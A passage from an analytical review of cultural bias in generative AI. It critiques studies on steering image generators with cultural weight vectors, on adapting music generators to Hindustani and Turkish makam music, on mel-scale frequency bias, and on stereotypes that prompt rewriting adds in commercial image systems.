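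To score images on both benchmarks, Malakouti's team asked GPT-4o for three ratings from 1 to 5. Alignment is how well the image shows the activity as it typically looks in that country. Hallucination is how much of the image is wrong for the activity or the country, and exaggeration is how overdone its cultural elements are. The last two count against an image, so the combined score, FAITH, reverses them:

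FAITH = (alignment + (6 − hallucination) + (6 − exaggeration)) / 3

On CULTIVate, the original model scored 3.44 for alignment, 1.92 for hallucination and 2.28 for exaggeration. Its FAITH score was therefore (3.44 + 4.08 + 3.72) / 3 = 3.75.

Exaggeration is the rating closest to representational harm, but it makes up only a third of the FAITH score, so a model can produce more exaggerated images and still score higher.

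### Synthetic images against photographs

The table gives results on CULTIVate at a strength of 0.7. For the last two columns, the team kept ten activities per country out of training and tested the model only on those.

| Vector learned from | FAITH | Exaggeration | FAITH, new activities | Exaggeration, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 3.75 | 2.28 | 3.69 | 2.35 |
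| Random numbers | 3.77 | 2.27 | not tested | not tested |
| Real photographs | 4.13 | 1.94 | 3.68 | 2.42 |
| Synthetic images | 4.46 | 2.00 | 3.82 | 2.44 |

The random vector had the same mean and variance as a real one, so its score of 3.77 shows that disturbing the weights doesn't help by itself.

The last two columns are less encouraging. On new activities, training on the photographs gave no gain, and training on the synthetic images gave a gain of 0.13, less than a fifth of the gain on activities the model had trained on. Exaggeration rose slightly with both. The results for new activities are based on only 160 images, and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so the 0.13 gain could be partly chance.

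The model therefore seems to have learned mostly about particular activities. Scores for games rose from 2.89 to 4.44, while scores for funerals barely changed (4.24 to 4.25). Stable Diffusion 1.5 was probably trained on few pictures of ayoayo, a Nigerian board game, so a handful of examples could help a lot with ayoayo and hardly at all with anything else. The model may also have copied some of the pictures, because it was trained on so few of them so many times. Malakouti and colleagues don't report checking for this.

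Annotators from ten countries also preferred the vector learned from synthetic images. They compared pairs of images for 274 prompts and chose the more culturally faithful one, and 62.1% of their judgements favoured the synthetic version. It won on 138 prompts, the photographs won on 68, and the other 68 were ties. The team had kept only 100 activities in those ten countries out of training, so most of the prompts must have covered activities that the models had already seen. The comparison didn't include images from the original model, and the annotators judged faithfulness, not stereotypes or offence.

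### How much of the vector to add

The team tried several strengths with the vectors learned from synthetic images:

| Strength | Alignment | Hallucination | Exaggeration | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 3.44 | 1.92 | 2.28 | 3.75 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 4.39 |
| 0.7 | 4.56 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 4.46 |
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.49 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 4.28 |
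| 2 | 1.38 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 1.59 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved FAITH but made the images more exaggerated than the original model's. Adding only part of the vector kept most of the improvement without the added exaggeration. Adding the vector at a strength of 2 made the images incoherent.

A strength of 0.7 gives the best FAITH, but a developer who cared mainly about stereotypes would choose 0.5. These scores come from activities the model had trained on, so the best strength for new activities could differ. On CulturalFrames, 0.7 was also best, but the gain was much smaller, from 4.26 to 4.39, and exaggeration hardly changed.

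Training only one of the network's nine blocks, in the half that builds the image back up, produced much of the benefit. Alignment reached 4.39 and exaggeration fell to 1.88, giving a FAITH score of 4.41, almost as good as training all nine blocks.

### Where the photographs came from

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many photographs the team used or whether anyone checked them. The photographs came from CULTIVate. According to *Culture in Action*, CULTIVate's makers took 20 pictures from Google for each activity, half found with an English search and half with a translated one, then kept the five with the highest CLIP scores.

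Five photographs for each of 576 activities comes to about 180 per country. If the team used them all, the photographs outnumbered the synthetic images, so a shortage of photographs is unlikely to explain the result.

Quality is a more likely explanation. In the same paper, CLIP scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of cultural faithfulness (−0.01 for countries in the Global South and 0.04 for those in the Global North). The main example is "elephant ant man", an Indonesian game like rock-paper-scissors. CLIP gave a higher score to an image containing elephants than to a more accurate one. A filter that scores images this way could easily have kept photographs of elephants and discarded photographs of the game.

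So the experiment compared synthetic images with search results picked by a poor filter, and it provides little evidence about photographs chosen with more care. *Where Culture Fades* also used web searches, but it had every picture checked by hand for authenticity and a sample reviewed by experts. Nobody seems to have compared that collection, or SCoFT's, with synthetic images.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) shows how much selection can matter in image recognition. It compared synthetic images with real ones from the generator's own training data. The real images most relevant to the task beat the synthetic ones. The paper criticises earlier studies for comparing targeted synthetic images with untargeted real ones, which is close to what happened here. Generators have improved since 2024, so the result might not hold today.

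### What newer generators pass on

The synthetic images came from DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, all much newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so part of the gain is an old model catching up with better ones. This helps a small team that can only afford to run an old open model, but not the company that builds the best generator, because there is no better model to supply its training images.

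Synthetic images do not remove the need for photographs, because the newer generators were trained on photographs too. If those generators were trained on hardly any photographs of Batak weddings, their synthetic images of Batak weddings will be of very little use for training another model.

Newer generators also produce stereotypes. In *CulturalFrames*, people marked 10% to 16% of each generator's images as stereotypical. The two closed models, GPT-Image and Imagen 3, matched the prompts best, but people in six of the ten countries found them more stereotypical than the open models. In *Culture in Action*, DALL-E 3 and Gemini had the highest exaggeration scores of six generators. The most exaggerated elements included sombreros at Mexican celebrations and minarets in the background of Turkish ones.

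When Malakouti and colleagues added images from three open generators to the training set, alignment fell from 4.56 to 4.26 and exaggeration rose from 2.00 to 2.18. They suspect that the open models' images were less accurate and more stereotypical. Lower accuracy is plausible, but in their own earlier scores the open models' images were less exaggerated than those from DALL-E 3 and Gemini.

Photographs were useful for correcting exaggeration. The team calculated how vectors learned from photographs differed from vectors learned from synthetic images in the five Global North countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States). They then added the average difference to the synthetic vectors for the other 11:

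corrected vector = synthetic vector + average of (photograph vector − synthetic vector)

Exaggeration in the Global South fell from 2.07 to 1.85, while FAITH stayed almost the same (4.44 and 4.43). Lowering the strength to 0.5 reduced exaggeration to 1.89 but lowered FAITH more, to 4.36. So photographs of life in France and Germany made images of Nigeria and Nepal less exaggerated. Presumably generated images are exaggerated in similar ways everywhere, and the photographs corrected this. This is the best evidence in the paper that real pictures still add something, although they didn't have to come from the culture whose images improved.

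### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o produced every score above except the annotators' preferences. In *Culture in Action*, its faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, much higher than CLIP's and not far below the 0.58 between one person's ratings and another's.

It is less clear that GPT-4o can judge exaggeration. The same paper compared three other automatic measures of exaggeration with people's ratings, but did not compare GPT-4o's. Even two people from the same country agreed only weakly on exaggeration (0.34). The finding that cultural vectors reduce exaggeration therefore depends on GPT-4o ratings that neither paper checked against people's.

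OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-4o, and two of the three generators used for the synthetic images, so GPT-4o may have favoured a familiar style. That can't explain the whole result, because the human annotators also preferred the synthetic version.

Agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China rated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, many of them chosen to divide the two groups. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the groups was −0.12. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality to many Americans and a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people. Six newer AI judges rarely used the bottom two points of the scale, even for images that the American group had rated that low.

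A judge can also be reliable for one community and nearly useless for another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for AI-generated stories with scores from representatives of five African communities. For the amaXhosa, who live mainly in South Africa, no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the representatives' scores. CULTIVate's human ratings came from only 11 of its 16 countries. The other five include South Africa and the Philippines, and the Philippines had the highest FAITH score after training (4.68).

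### Interference between countries

SCoFT needs a separate model for each country, which is inconvenient for a product with users in many countries. Vectors can be added, so one model could in principle cover them all. *CultureMERT* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to combine musical cultures.

Simple averaging works badly with images. The Iranian vector alone raised FAITH from 3.31 to 3.89 for Iran and from 2.64 to 3.12 for Turkey, but lowered it from 3.79 to 2.80 for China and from 3.92 to 2.48 for the United States. This pattern is better evidence than the random vector result that the vectors contain something specific to a country, because training that only made pictures look more polished should have raised the score for the United States too.

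When Malakouti and colleagues averaged the vectors for Iran, the United States and China, the gain over the original model fell from 0.58 to 0.14 for Iran and was 0.03 for China. They call this interference. Some of it may be dilution, since averaging three vectors applies each one at a third of its strength.

Their first fix, Cultural Activation Preservation (CAP), changes the training. While the model learns from pictures of Iran, it also receives captioned pictures from other countries, and a penalty discourages any change in how its internal layers respond to them:

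total loss = ordinary diffusion loss + 0.1 × change in responses to other countries

Merging the same three vectors gave an average alignment of 3.85 with CAP and 3.41 without it across Iran, the United States, China and Turkey, compared with 3.42 for the original model. However, CAP works by preserving how the original model depicts other countries, so it may also preserve the stereotypes. The team reports no human ratings for CAP.

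The other fix, descriptor-guided merging, makes a vector for a country that has no training pictures. Language models write short descriptions of each country's clothes, objects, settings, gestures and seating arrangements, and a program measures how similar these descriptions are between countries. Only countries with above-average similarity contribute to the new vector. In an invented example, Nepal's similarity is 0.9 to India, 0.8 to China and 0.4 to France, which averages 0.7. India is 0.2 above the average and China is 0.1 above it, so India's vector gets two-thirds of the weight, China's gets one-third, and France's gets none.

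The team combined this with TIES, an existing merging method that keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts in their direction. For countries left out of training, the combination scored 3.82 on FAITH, compared with 3.43 for TIES alone and 3.75 for the original model. A country's own vector did far better, at 4.46.

Annotators from 11 countries then ranked the three versions for 301 prompts, from 1 for the most faithful to 3 for the least. Descriptor-guided merging came first in 10 of the 11 countries, with an average rank of 1.72 overall, compared with 2.08 for the original model and 2.20 for TIES alone. The annotators agreed fairly well. This is the paper's only test in which people compared a cultural vector with the original model, and it showed a clearer improvement than GPT-4o's evaluation did.

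The method deliberately builds images of one country from images of its neighbours. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants in the study by Qadri's team complained about this kind of result, saying that images of their countries looked Indian. The annotators who evaluated this method had to pick the most faithful of three images, so they could choose one that still looked partly like another country.

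The descriptions are another weak point. Similarity between the descriptions correlated at 0.75 with similarity between the vectors, which the team takes as a sign that the vectors capture real cultural relationships. But language models wrote the descriptions and image generators made the training pictures, so both could contain the same web clichés about which countries are alike.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

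Both benchmarks treat each country as one culture. Nayak and colleagues did this partly because their main source, an educational website called the Cultural Atlas, is organised by country, and partly because it made raters easier to recruit. They warn that this approach can overlook minorities and diaspora communities. CULTIVate uses the same website, so the two benchmarks may share its omissions.

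Research on language systems has the same problem. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of that research, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main stand-in for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Grouping people by language would separate Tamil speakers from Hindi speakers, but it would put Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain together.

A national average for India hides regional differences. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five regions about everyday customs. On 132 questions, at least four of the five people within every region agreed, but all five regions shared the same answer on only 52 of those questions (39.4%). For example, when asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, while people in Central India named kite flying.

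The real level of agreement is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Five people are also a small sample for a region of hundreds of millions. Still, when language models had to choose between regional answers to a question about India in general, they picked those from North and Central India 30% to 40% more often than expected by chance. Image generators may well have a similar bias, which models trained on their output would inherit.

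Malakouti and colleagues acknowledge that country-level vectors miss this diversity, and suggest that further fine-tuning could produce more specific ones. But a Tamil vector would need Tamil pictures. CULTIVate has one wedding prompt per country, and each of the three newer generators made one picture from it. The Indian vector's only direct training data on weddings was therefore three synthetic pictures, and nothing in a prompt for a wedding in India specifically calls for a Tamil one.

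## Hindustani and Turkish makam music: adapting Western-trained generators

Music researchers have tried much the same remedy as SCoFT. They take a generator trained mostly on Western recordings and train it a little further on music from one tradition. Their main test cases are Hindustani (North Indian classical) music and Turkish makam music.

### A million hours, mostly without a region

*Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) audits 152 papers that each introduced a music dataset, totalling over one million hours of audio. It reports that about 86% of the hours come from the Global North and 14.6% from the Global South.

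The team took each dataset's genres and regions from the paper that introduced it or, for datasets of more than 10,000 hours, from the labels on individual files. If neither source gave this information, they left the dataset out. This excluded 7.9% of the datasets, which together contain 5,772 hours of music.

The paper's regional totals add up to only about 11,500 hours, so its regional percentages cover just 1% of the million hours of audio. Most of the rest seems to have had a genre label but no region, including most of the 228,000 hours of pop. "Global North" includes East Asia, which supplied about a quarter of the 11,500 hours, while Europe and North America together supplied 61%.

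Even so, the labelled hours would have to be very unrepresentative to change the overall picture. Africa has about 16% of the people in the regions the team compared, but only 27.5 hours of music, or 0.24% of the labelled total. Its share of the unlabelled 99% would have to be almost 70 times as high to match its share of the population.

Mehta and colleagues assume that a model performs a style in proportion to how much of it was in the training data. In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested models' output. They used Google's Gemini to write style descriptions and lyrics based on 9,300 artists from 79 countries, and gave these to four commercial generators. They then measured how far the resulting 73,792 tracks were from the artists' real recordings.

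All four generators produced music that was further from real music for Africa and South Asia than for North America. On one version of the measure, where lower is closer, Suno scored 6.6 for North America and 14.9 for South Asia. Udio scored 5.8 and 7.2, so a gap as large as Suno's isn't inevitable. Both systems are closed, so it is hard to say what Udio did differently.

Suno's ghazals (a South Asian form of sung poetry) and opera were both closer to real pop than to real music in their own styles. Suno did nearly as well on K-pop as on mainstream styles, but badly on Australian pub rock. How much of a style is available online may therefore matter more than whether it is Western.

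### Ragas, makams and microtones

A raga is a melodic framework that defines which notes a Hindustani musician uses and what mood to create. A makam serves a similar purpose in Turkish music. Both traditions also have named rhythmic cycles, called *taal* in Hindustani music and *usul* in Turkish music. Performers slide between notes and ornament them, and these movements are part of the melody.

A piano divides the octave, which is a doubling of frequency, into 12 equal steps called semitones, so each note's frequency is about 1.059 times that of the note below. A microtone is any interval smaller than a semitone. For example, the A above middle C is 440 Hz and the next piano note up is 466 Hz. A note a quarter-tone above the A, halfway between the two, is about 453 Hz.

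A generator that has learned only piano notes will play 440 or 466 Hz instead, and either one changes the melody. Mehta and colleagues warn that Suno may do this to Middle Eastern maqam music, and that a prompt for a raga may produce a Western pop tune played on a sitar. They offer examples to listen to but don't report how often either problem happens. Someone who doesn't know the tradition might hear the sitar and assume the rest is right too.

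Some systems are less suited to these traditions than others. About half of the music-generation papers in the audit describe systems that produce written notes instead of sound, in formats designed around Western music. MusicGen and Mustango, the two generators the group later adapted, produce sound directly, so they could play 453 Hz if they had learned to. But Mustango's original training included chord progressions as a guide, and ragas aren't built on chords. Its developers had also expanded 5,000 captioned clips to 37,000 by making altered versions, and only 2.6% of the result was Asian music.

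### Dunya and the adapters

Dunya is a collection of more than 1,300 hours of recordings from the CompMusic research project. It is organised by tradition and covers Hindustani music, Carnatic music (the classical music of South India), Turkish makam, Beijing opera and Arab-Andalusian music. Its labels include details specific to each tradition, such as a recording's raga or makam.

For their next project, *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025) took 329 hours of Hindustani music and 270 hours of makam from Dunya. The audit had found only 589 hours of music for all of South Asia, so if it counted these recordings, the Hindustani music used in this one project made up more than half of that total.

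The team cut the recordings into 30-second clips and kept 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam for training. They turned each clip's labels into a prompt, such as "Hindustani Classical with Tanpura, Tabla, Voice, Harmonium in Bhairavi raga in Teental". The Hindustani recordings cover 200 ragas, so the average raga had only about an hour of training music, compared with about an hour and a half for the average makam.

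An adapter is a small module inserted into an existing model. Training changes only the adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. LoRA, which Sakana AI used for Evo-Ukiyoe, corrects existing layers, while an adapter adds new ones. The simplest kind compresses the signal passing through the model, transforms it, expands it again and adds the result to the original signal:

new signal = old signal + expand(transform(compress(old signal)))

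If the added part is zero, the model behaves exactly as before. The adapters had between 2 million and 70 million parameters, at most about 5% of the original model's size.

Mehta and colleagues compared three types of adapter. Fully connected adapters are the simplest, but they worked only with MusicGen. Convolutional adapters combine neighbouring moments in the music, which should suit short ornaments and slides. Transformer adapters can relate any two moments, which should suit longer melodic development.

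Adapters worked much better in MusicGen's final layers than in its middle layers, where they often reduced the output to loud beeps or static, even for prompts that the original model handled well. The team suspects that the middle layers contain basic knowledge of rhythm and timbre, and that a few hundred hours of music is too little to retrain them safely.

### Two listeners and a Fréchet distance

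Adapters with about 40 million parameters generally worked best. Smaller ones seemed unable to learn enough, and the largest sometimes made the output worse. The table compares each generator's best results at that size. A lower Fréchet audio distance (FAD) is better.

| | Hindustani | Turkish makam |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, best FAD | 10.0 (convolutional) | 13.0 (transformer) |
| Mustango, best FAD | 6.4 (convolutional) | 8.39 (convolutional) |
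| Listeners' favourite | MusicGen, convolutional | MusicGen, transformer |

Mustango scored better on FAD for both traditions, while listeners preferred MusicGen. Mustango used a wider range of instruments, rhythms and melodies, but its notes were often out of time or out of tune. MusicGen's output was clearer and more repetitive. FAD compares whole sets of clips, so a model's score can improve with variety that a person judging two clips at a time wouldn't notice.

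For makam, the paper attributes Mustango's second place to a higher FAD than MusicGen's, but its own figures show a lower FAD for Mustango.

FAD may also be unreliable for this music. The team calculated it with the PANN-CNN14 network. Their earlier paper, *Missing Melodies*, found that 67.5% of that network's training clips contained guitar, piano or drums, while sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appeared in under 3%. The network may therefore represent the sound of a sitar too crudely for FAD to reflect a wrong note.

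The listening test is weak too. One music expert and one keen listener judged both traditions, using ten prompts for each pair of models. They compared the clips for clarity, pleasantness and freedom from unwanted noise, but weren't asked to check whether a clip was in the right raga. Mustango's clips lasted only ten seconds, which is too short to show how a raga develops.

A bigger problem is that neither test included MusicGen or Mustango without an adapter, so the results show which adapter worked best, but not whether any of them improved on the original model.

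The group's earlier study, *Music for All*, is more relevant to that question. It tested adapters on the same two generators and traditions, without varying the adapters' type, size or position, and got mixed results. Mehta and his colleagues worked at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The university's news article *Identifying bias in generative music models* reports moderate improvements in some cases and quotes Mehta as saying that the process "isn't as trivial as simply adding an adapter".

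MBZUAI adds that the findings suggest developers will also have to fix the imbalance in the original training data. The group didn't train a generator from scratch on a balanced collection, so this is untested. *Boogu-Image-0.1* makes a similar argument about changing pretraining, also without testing it.

### Training on one tradition to help another

A tradition with few recordings might benefit from a related one with more. *CultureMERT* tested this with MERT, a model that analyses music but doesn't generate it. MERT had been trained on 1,000 hours of mostly Western music. The researchers trained a separate version further on each tradition, using 200 hours each of Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic music and 50 hours of Greek traditional music. They trained another version on all 650 hours.

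They then trained a small classifier to predict labels such as makam, raga and instrument from each version's output. The scores below show how reliably the classifier ranked recordings with a given label above those without it, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Further training | Makam | Hindustani | Carnatic | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 82.4 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Makam | 88.7 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 84.6 |
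| Hindustani | 88.3 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 84.2 |
| Carnatic | 88.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| Greek | 86.7 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 85.0 |
| All four | 89.6 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 86.9 |

Carnatic training was the most useful for other traditions. It improved the makam score almost as much as makam training did, which the researchers attribute to the melodic modes, microtones and improvisation that both traditions use. Greek training made the Greek score slightly worse, perhaps because there was so little of it.

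The makam score rose by at least 3.5 points whichever tradition the researchers used for the extra training, so the gains may have less to do with culture than they appear to. None of the versions received 200 extra hours of Western music, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more training alone.

A second study makes the gains look smaller still. In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested the same MERT model on the same collections without training it further. They added together the output of its last four layers before training the classifier. The scores were 88.2 for makam, 86.6 for Hindustani, 81.0 for Carnatic and 85.6 for Greek. The Carnatic score is higher than that of the version trained on all four traditions.

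The original MERT model seems to have already contained much of the relevant information, though other details of the two set-ups may differ. Richards and colleagues found something similar when they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier. However, Papaioannou and colleagues compared five models and found that they still did worse on traditions further from Western music, especially when they had only a few labelled examples.

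*CultureMERT* also merged the four single-tradition models into one, as Malakouti and colleagues did with image models for different countries. With each model added at a strength of 0.2, the merged model did almost as well on average as the model trained on all four traditions together, and slightly better than the original model on Western music. Merging caused much less interference here than it did for images, though labelling music is an easier task than generating it.

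### A limit in Korean singing

Transfer between traditions didn't extend to Korean traditional singing. For *Gugak-VocalSet*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 professional singers performing 305 tracks, or 24.5 hours, from repertoire that the National Gugak Center in Seoul had selected. Fourteen specialists then marked the *sigimsae*, the bends, slides and ornaments that help define a Korean melody. Two pieces with the same scale can belong to different regional styles because their sigimsae differ.

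The team tested whether models could sort these Korean ornaments into 17 types. On a score where 1 is perfect, the original MERT reached 0.358 and the version trained on all four Turkish, Indian and Greek traditions reached 0.316, so the added training made MERT slightly worse at this task. A small network trained from scratch on only the pitch curve reached 0.441.

Han and colleagues conclude that including the target tradition in training is important. That is plausible, but the task also differed from the earlier one. Most of these ornaments last less than half a second, and a model can learn to recognise ragas across 30 seconds of music without getting better at identifying such short ornaments. People also find the categories hard to tell apart. Two team members who labelled the same recordings independently gave matching ornaments the same label only 56% of the time.

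Recording new music avoids many of the problems of taking it from the web, but it can change the music. The singers kept to a fixed pitch and a metronome to make the tracks easier to compare, and some said this felt unnatural. Engineers also corrected the pitch and tempo, although the release includes the original recordings. A generator trained only on the corrected versions could learn a form of Korean singing that is more regular in pitch and tempo than what people perform.

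### Bengali songs in written notation

Large language models can write music as text, which might let developers do without recordings. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two Bengali repertoires, the songs of Rabindranath Tagore and those of Kazi Nazrul Islam. Each of 33 models first answered 504 multiple-choice questions about South Asian music. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, got between 85% and 91% right on each of the test's three parts.

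ChatMusician, a model fine-tuned on Western written music, did worst, scoring 12% on music theory when guessing would give about 25%. The score was this low partly because the model produced nonsense instead of choosing an answer. Specialised training in one musical tradition can therefore be useless or even harmful for another.

The researchers then asked nine of the models to write songs in ABC notation, which represents notes with letters and numbers. Three people with formal music training judged 20 songs from each model. They recognised 95% of Gemini's songs as South Asian classical music, but only 40% as the requested style, Tagore's or Nazrul's. GPT-4o and a much smaller open model also scored 40% on style.

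The 40% figure represents eight of 20 songs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Newer models have also replaced all three. But the gap between 95% and 40% suggests that a model can produce something recognisably South Asian without capturing a particular composer's style, just as the images of Indian weddings were always North Indian.

ABC notation may also partly explain the result. It can't represent a continuous slide or a microtone, so even a perfect model would have to leave them out. The researchers transcribed 100 real songs into the same notation but don't report asking the judges to identify any. If the judges had recognised only 60% of the real ones, 40% would look much better.

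Automatic checks were little help. One model kept to the requested scale almost perfectly, yet the judges didn't recognise the requested style in any of its songs.

### Bias in the frequency bands

Even a balanced collection of recordings might not be enough if a model discards the relevant details before it learns anything. Many audio systems first measure how much energy a sound has in each of several frequency bands. They usually space the bands according to the mel scale, which comes from listening experiments that researchers published in 1940:

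mel value = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency ÷ 700)

The bands are evenly spaced in mels, so they get wider in hertz as the pitch rises. With 40 bands, the spacing around 400 Hz is about 70 Hz. A quarter-tone there is only about 12 Hz, so two notes that differ by a quarter-tone often fall in the same band.

In *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) trained versions of the same small network that divided up audio frequencies in different ways. The version using the mel scale averaged 72.4% on Western collections and 56.7% on Hindustani, Carnatic, Turkish and Arab-Andalusian ones, a gap of 15.7 points. Chauhan had also worked on *Missing Melodies*.

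This gap isn't good evidence of bias, because the tasks were different. For Western music, the network had to choose among eight or ten genres, such as rock and jazz. For the other traditions, it had to identify the raga, the makam or, in Arab-Andalusian music, the *mizan*, a rhythmic pattern. This is probably much harder than telling rock from jazz, since the Hindustani collection alone has 195 ragas.

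The comparison between frequency scales is more useful because the tasks stayed the same. The constant-Q transform, which spaces its frequency bands by musical interval, raised the non-Western score to 65.3% and the Western score to only 72.9%, cutting the gap between them by about half. In a separate test, accuracy at recognising quarter-tones rose from 67.4% to 84.2%, while accuracy for semitones barely changed.

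The better method used 12 bands per octave, one for each Western semitone, so its advantage probably came from having much narrower bands than the mel scale at low pitches, not from being designed for ragas. The tasks may also explain part of the difference, since identifying a raga depends more on exact pitch than identifying rock does. If the Western recordings had been labelled by key, the mel scale might have done badly on them too.

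The finding doesn't apply directly to MusicGen, which uses a program called EnCodec to convert sound into a sequence of codes, but MusicGen could have a similar problem. *CultureMERT*, which also relies on EnCodec, warns that it may represent other traditions poorly because it was trained on Western music. If EnCodec blurs a quarter-tone, an adapter trained on its codes would have trouble restoring it. Nobody seems to have tested this with Hindustani or makam recordings.

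### Harm to musicians and listeners

None of these studies measured harm to musicians or listeners. Listeners judged how the clips sounded or which style they belonged to, and nobody reported asking them whether a clip was demeaning. None of the studies included a survey like SCoFT's on stereotypes and offensiveness.

Mehta and colleagues warn in *Missing Melodies* that neglect by AI systems could help drive musical traditions to extinction. But their audit counts hours of music and research papers, which can't show whether a tradition is losing performers or audiences. A more direct study might track sitar players' earnings or ask students where they first heard a raga.

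Some possible harms would be easier to test. *Noise2Music* (2023), a paper on a text-to-music generator, warns that the model could produce caricatures such as "mock Spanish" when asked for Latin music. It also notes that a clip may sound authentic only to people outside the tradition. Researchers could play such clips to people inside and outside the tradition and ask both groups what they noticed. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, lists evaluating cultural representation in generated music as future research.

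Mehta and colleagues recommend that a model refuse to generate music in styles it has never learned. This would prevent a fake maqam from misleading listeners, but it would also leave the tradition out, which Katzman and colleagues would probably call erasure. A refusal that explained the reason and linked to real recordings might do less harm than either a fake or an unexplained refusal.

Better adapters could create new problems for the performers on the recordings. The adapter study released its datasets and models but doesn't discuss whether the musicians agreed to this use. *CultureMERT*, which also used CompMusic recordings, relied partly on data obtained under agreements for research use. The paper advises against using its models to generate music without attention to licensing and the consent of the communities or the data's curators, but a university curator can give that consent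 without asking the singer.

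## Prompt revision: stereotypes added before the image model runs

The fine-tuning methods in earlier sections all change the model that produces the images or music. In many commercial image generators, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, found that this step adds its own stereotypes, such as pyramids behind a person exercising in Egypt. Training the image model on better pictures of Egypt wouldn't remove these stereotypes.

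### Why companies rewrite prompts

In a harmless example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the language model adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the picture should have a warm style. Short prompts leave out many details, and adding them usually makes the image look better.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives other reasons for rewriting prompts. Rewriting lets the company remove the names of public figures and change who appears in the images. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse people into the prompts. When Urman and colleagues later sent DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family", the rewritten version described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy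 and a Middle Eastern toddler.

OpenAI warned at the time that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning and "potentially carry inherent biases". Early versions sometimes added people that users hadn't requested. Tuning raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how closely the rewritten prompts matched what OpenAI wanted. A second round of rewriting by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without this step, partly because it would have slowed the system.

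Most people who use these products never see the rewritten prompt. Developers can often read it, but they can't always turn the rewriting off. Microsoft offered no way to disable it for DALL-E 3 on its Azure service. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains how to switch it off for Imagen 4 but warns that the images may get worse.

### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

Urman's team wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They kept one English version of each prompt with no country named and wrote 31 more that each paired a language with a place, such as Italian with "in Italy" added. Native speakers checked the translations. The team released the resulting 8,960 prompts as a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. They ran it on DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and analysed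 the rewritten prompts separately from the images.

One of the team's Arabic prompts translates as "a person doing sports in Egypt". DALL-E 3's rewriter expanded it to describe an Egyptian person in light sportswear running beside the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background. The team calculated two scores from rewritten prompts like this one.

The first is markedness, which is the distance between this text and the rewritten version of "a person doing sports" with no country:

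markedness = 1 − cos(rewrite without country, rewrite with country)

As in the comparison of Indian and American essays, a language model converts each text into a vector. If the cosine similarity of the two sports prompts were 0.6 (an invented figure), the markedness would be 0.4. The team averages the markedness over all the prompts for a country.

A living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio, so high markedness is a problem only when some countries get much more of it than others. The score mixes the effect of the country with that of the language, because the version without a country was always in English. GPT-Image-1.5 returned more than half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, and the team had to machine-translate them before scoring.

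The second score, flattening, is meant to detect a few words that the rewriter inserts whatever the subject. A word is distinctive of Egypt if the rewriter often adds it for Egypt and rarely for other places. "Pyramid" was the most distinctive Egyptian word for all three systems. The score has two parts:

prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all the different words the rewriter added

spread = prompts containing any of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

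flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

The sports prompt counts towards Egypt's spread because it contains "pyramids". If 224 of the 280 Egyptian prompts contained at least one of the top ten words, the spread would be 0.8. With a prevalence of 0.2, the flattening score would be 0.5. (These figures are also invented.)

### Pyramids, sombreros and snow

The United States was the least marked country in all three systems, with scores from 0.21 to 0.31. Britain came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa were among the most marked, but Finland had the highest score, 0.47 with DALL-E 3.

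The table lists the five most distinctive words that each rewriter added.

| Country | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
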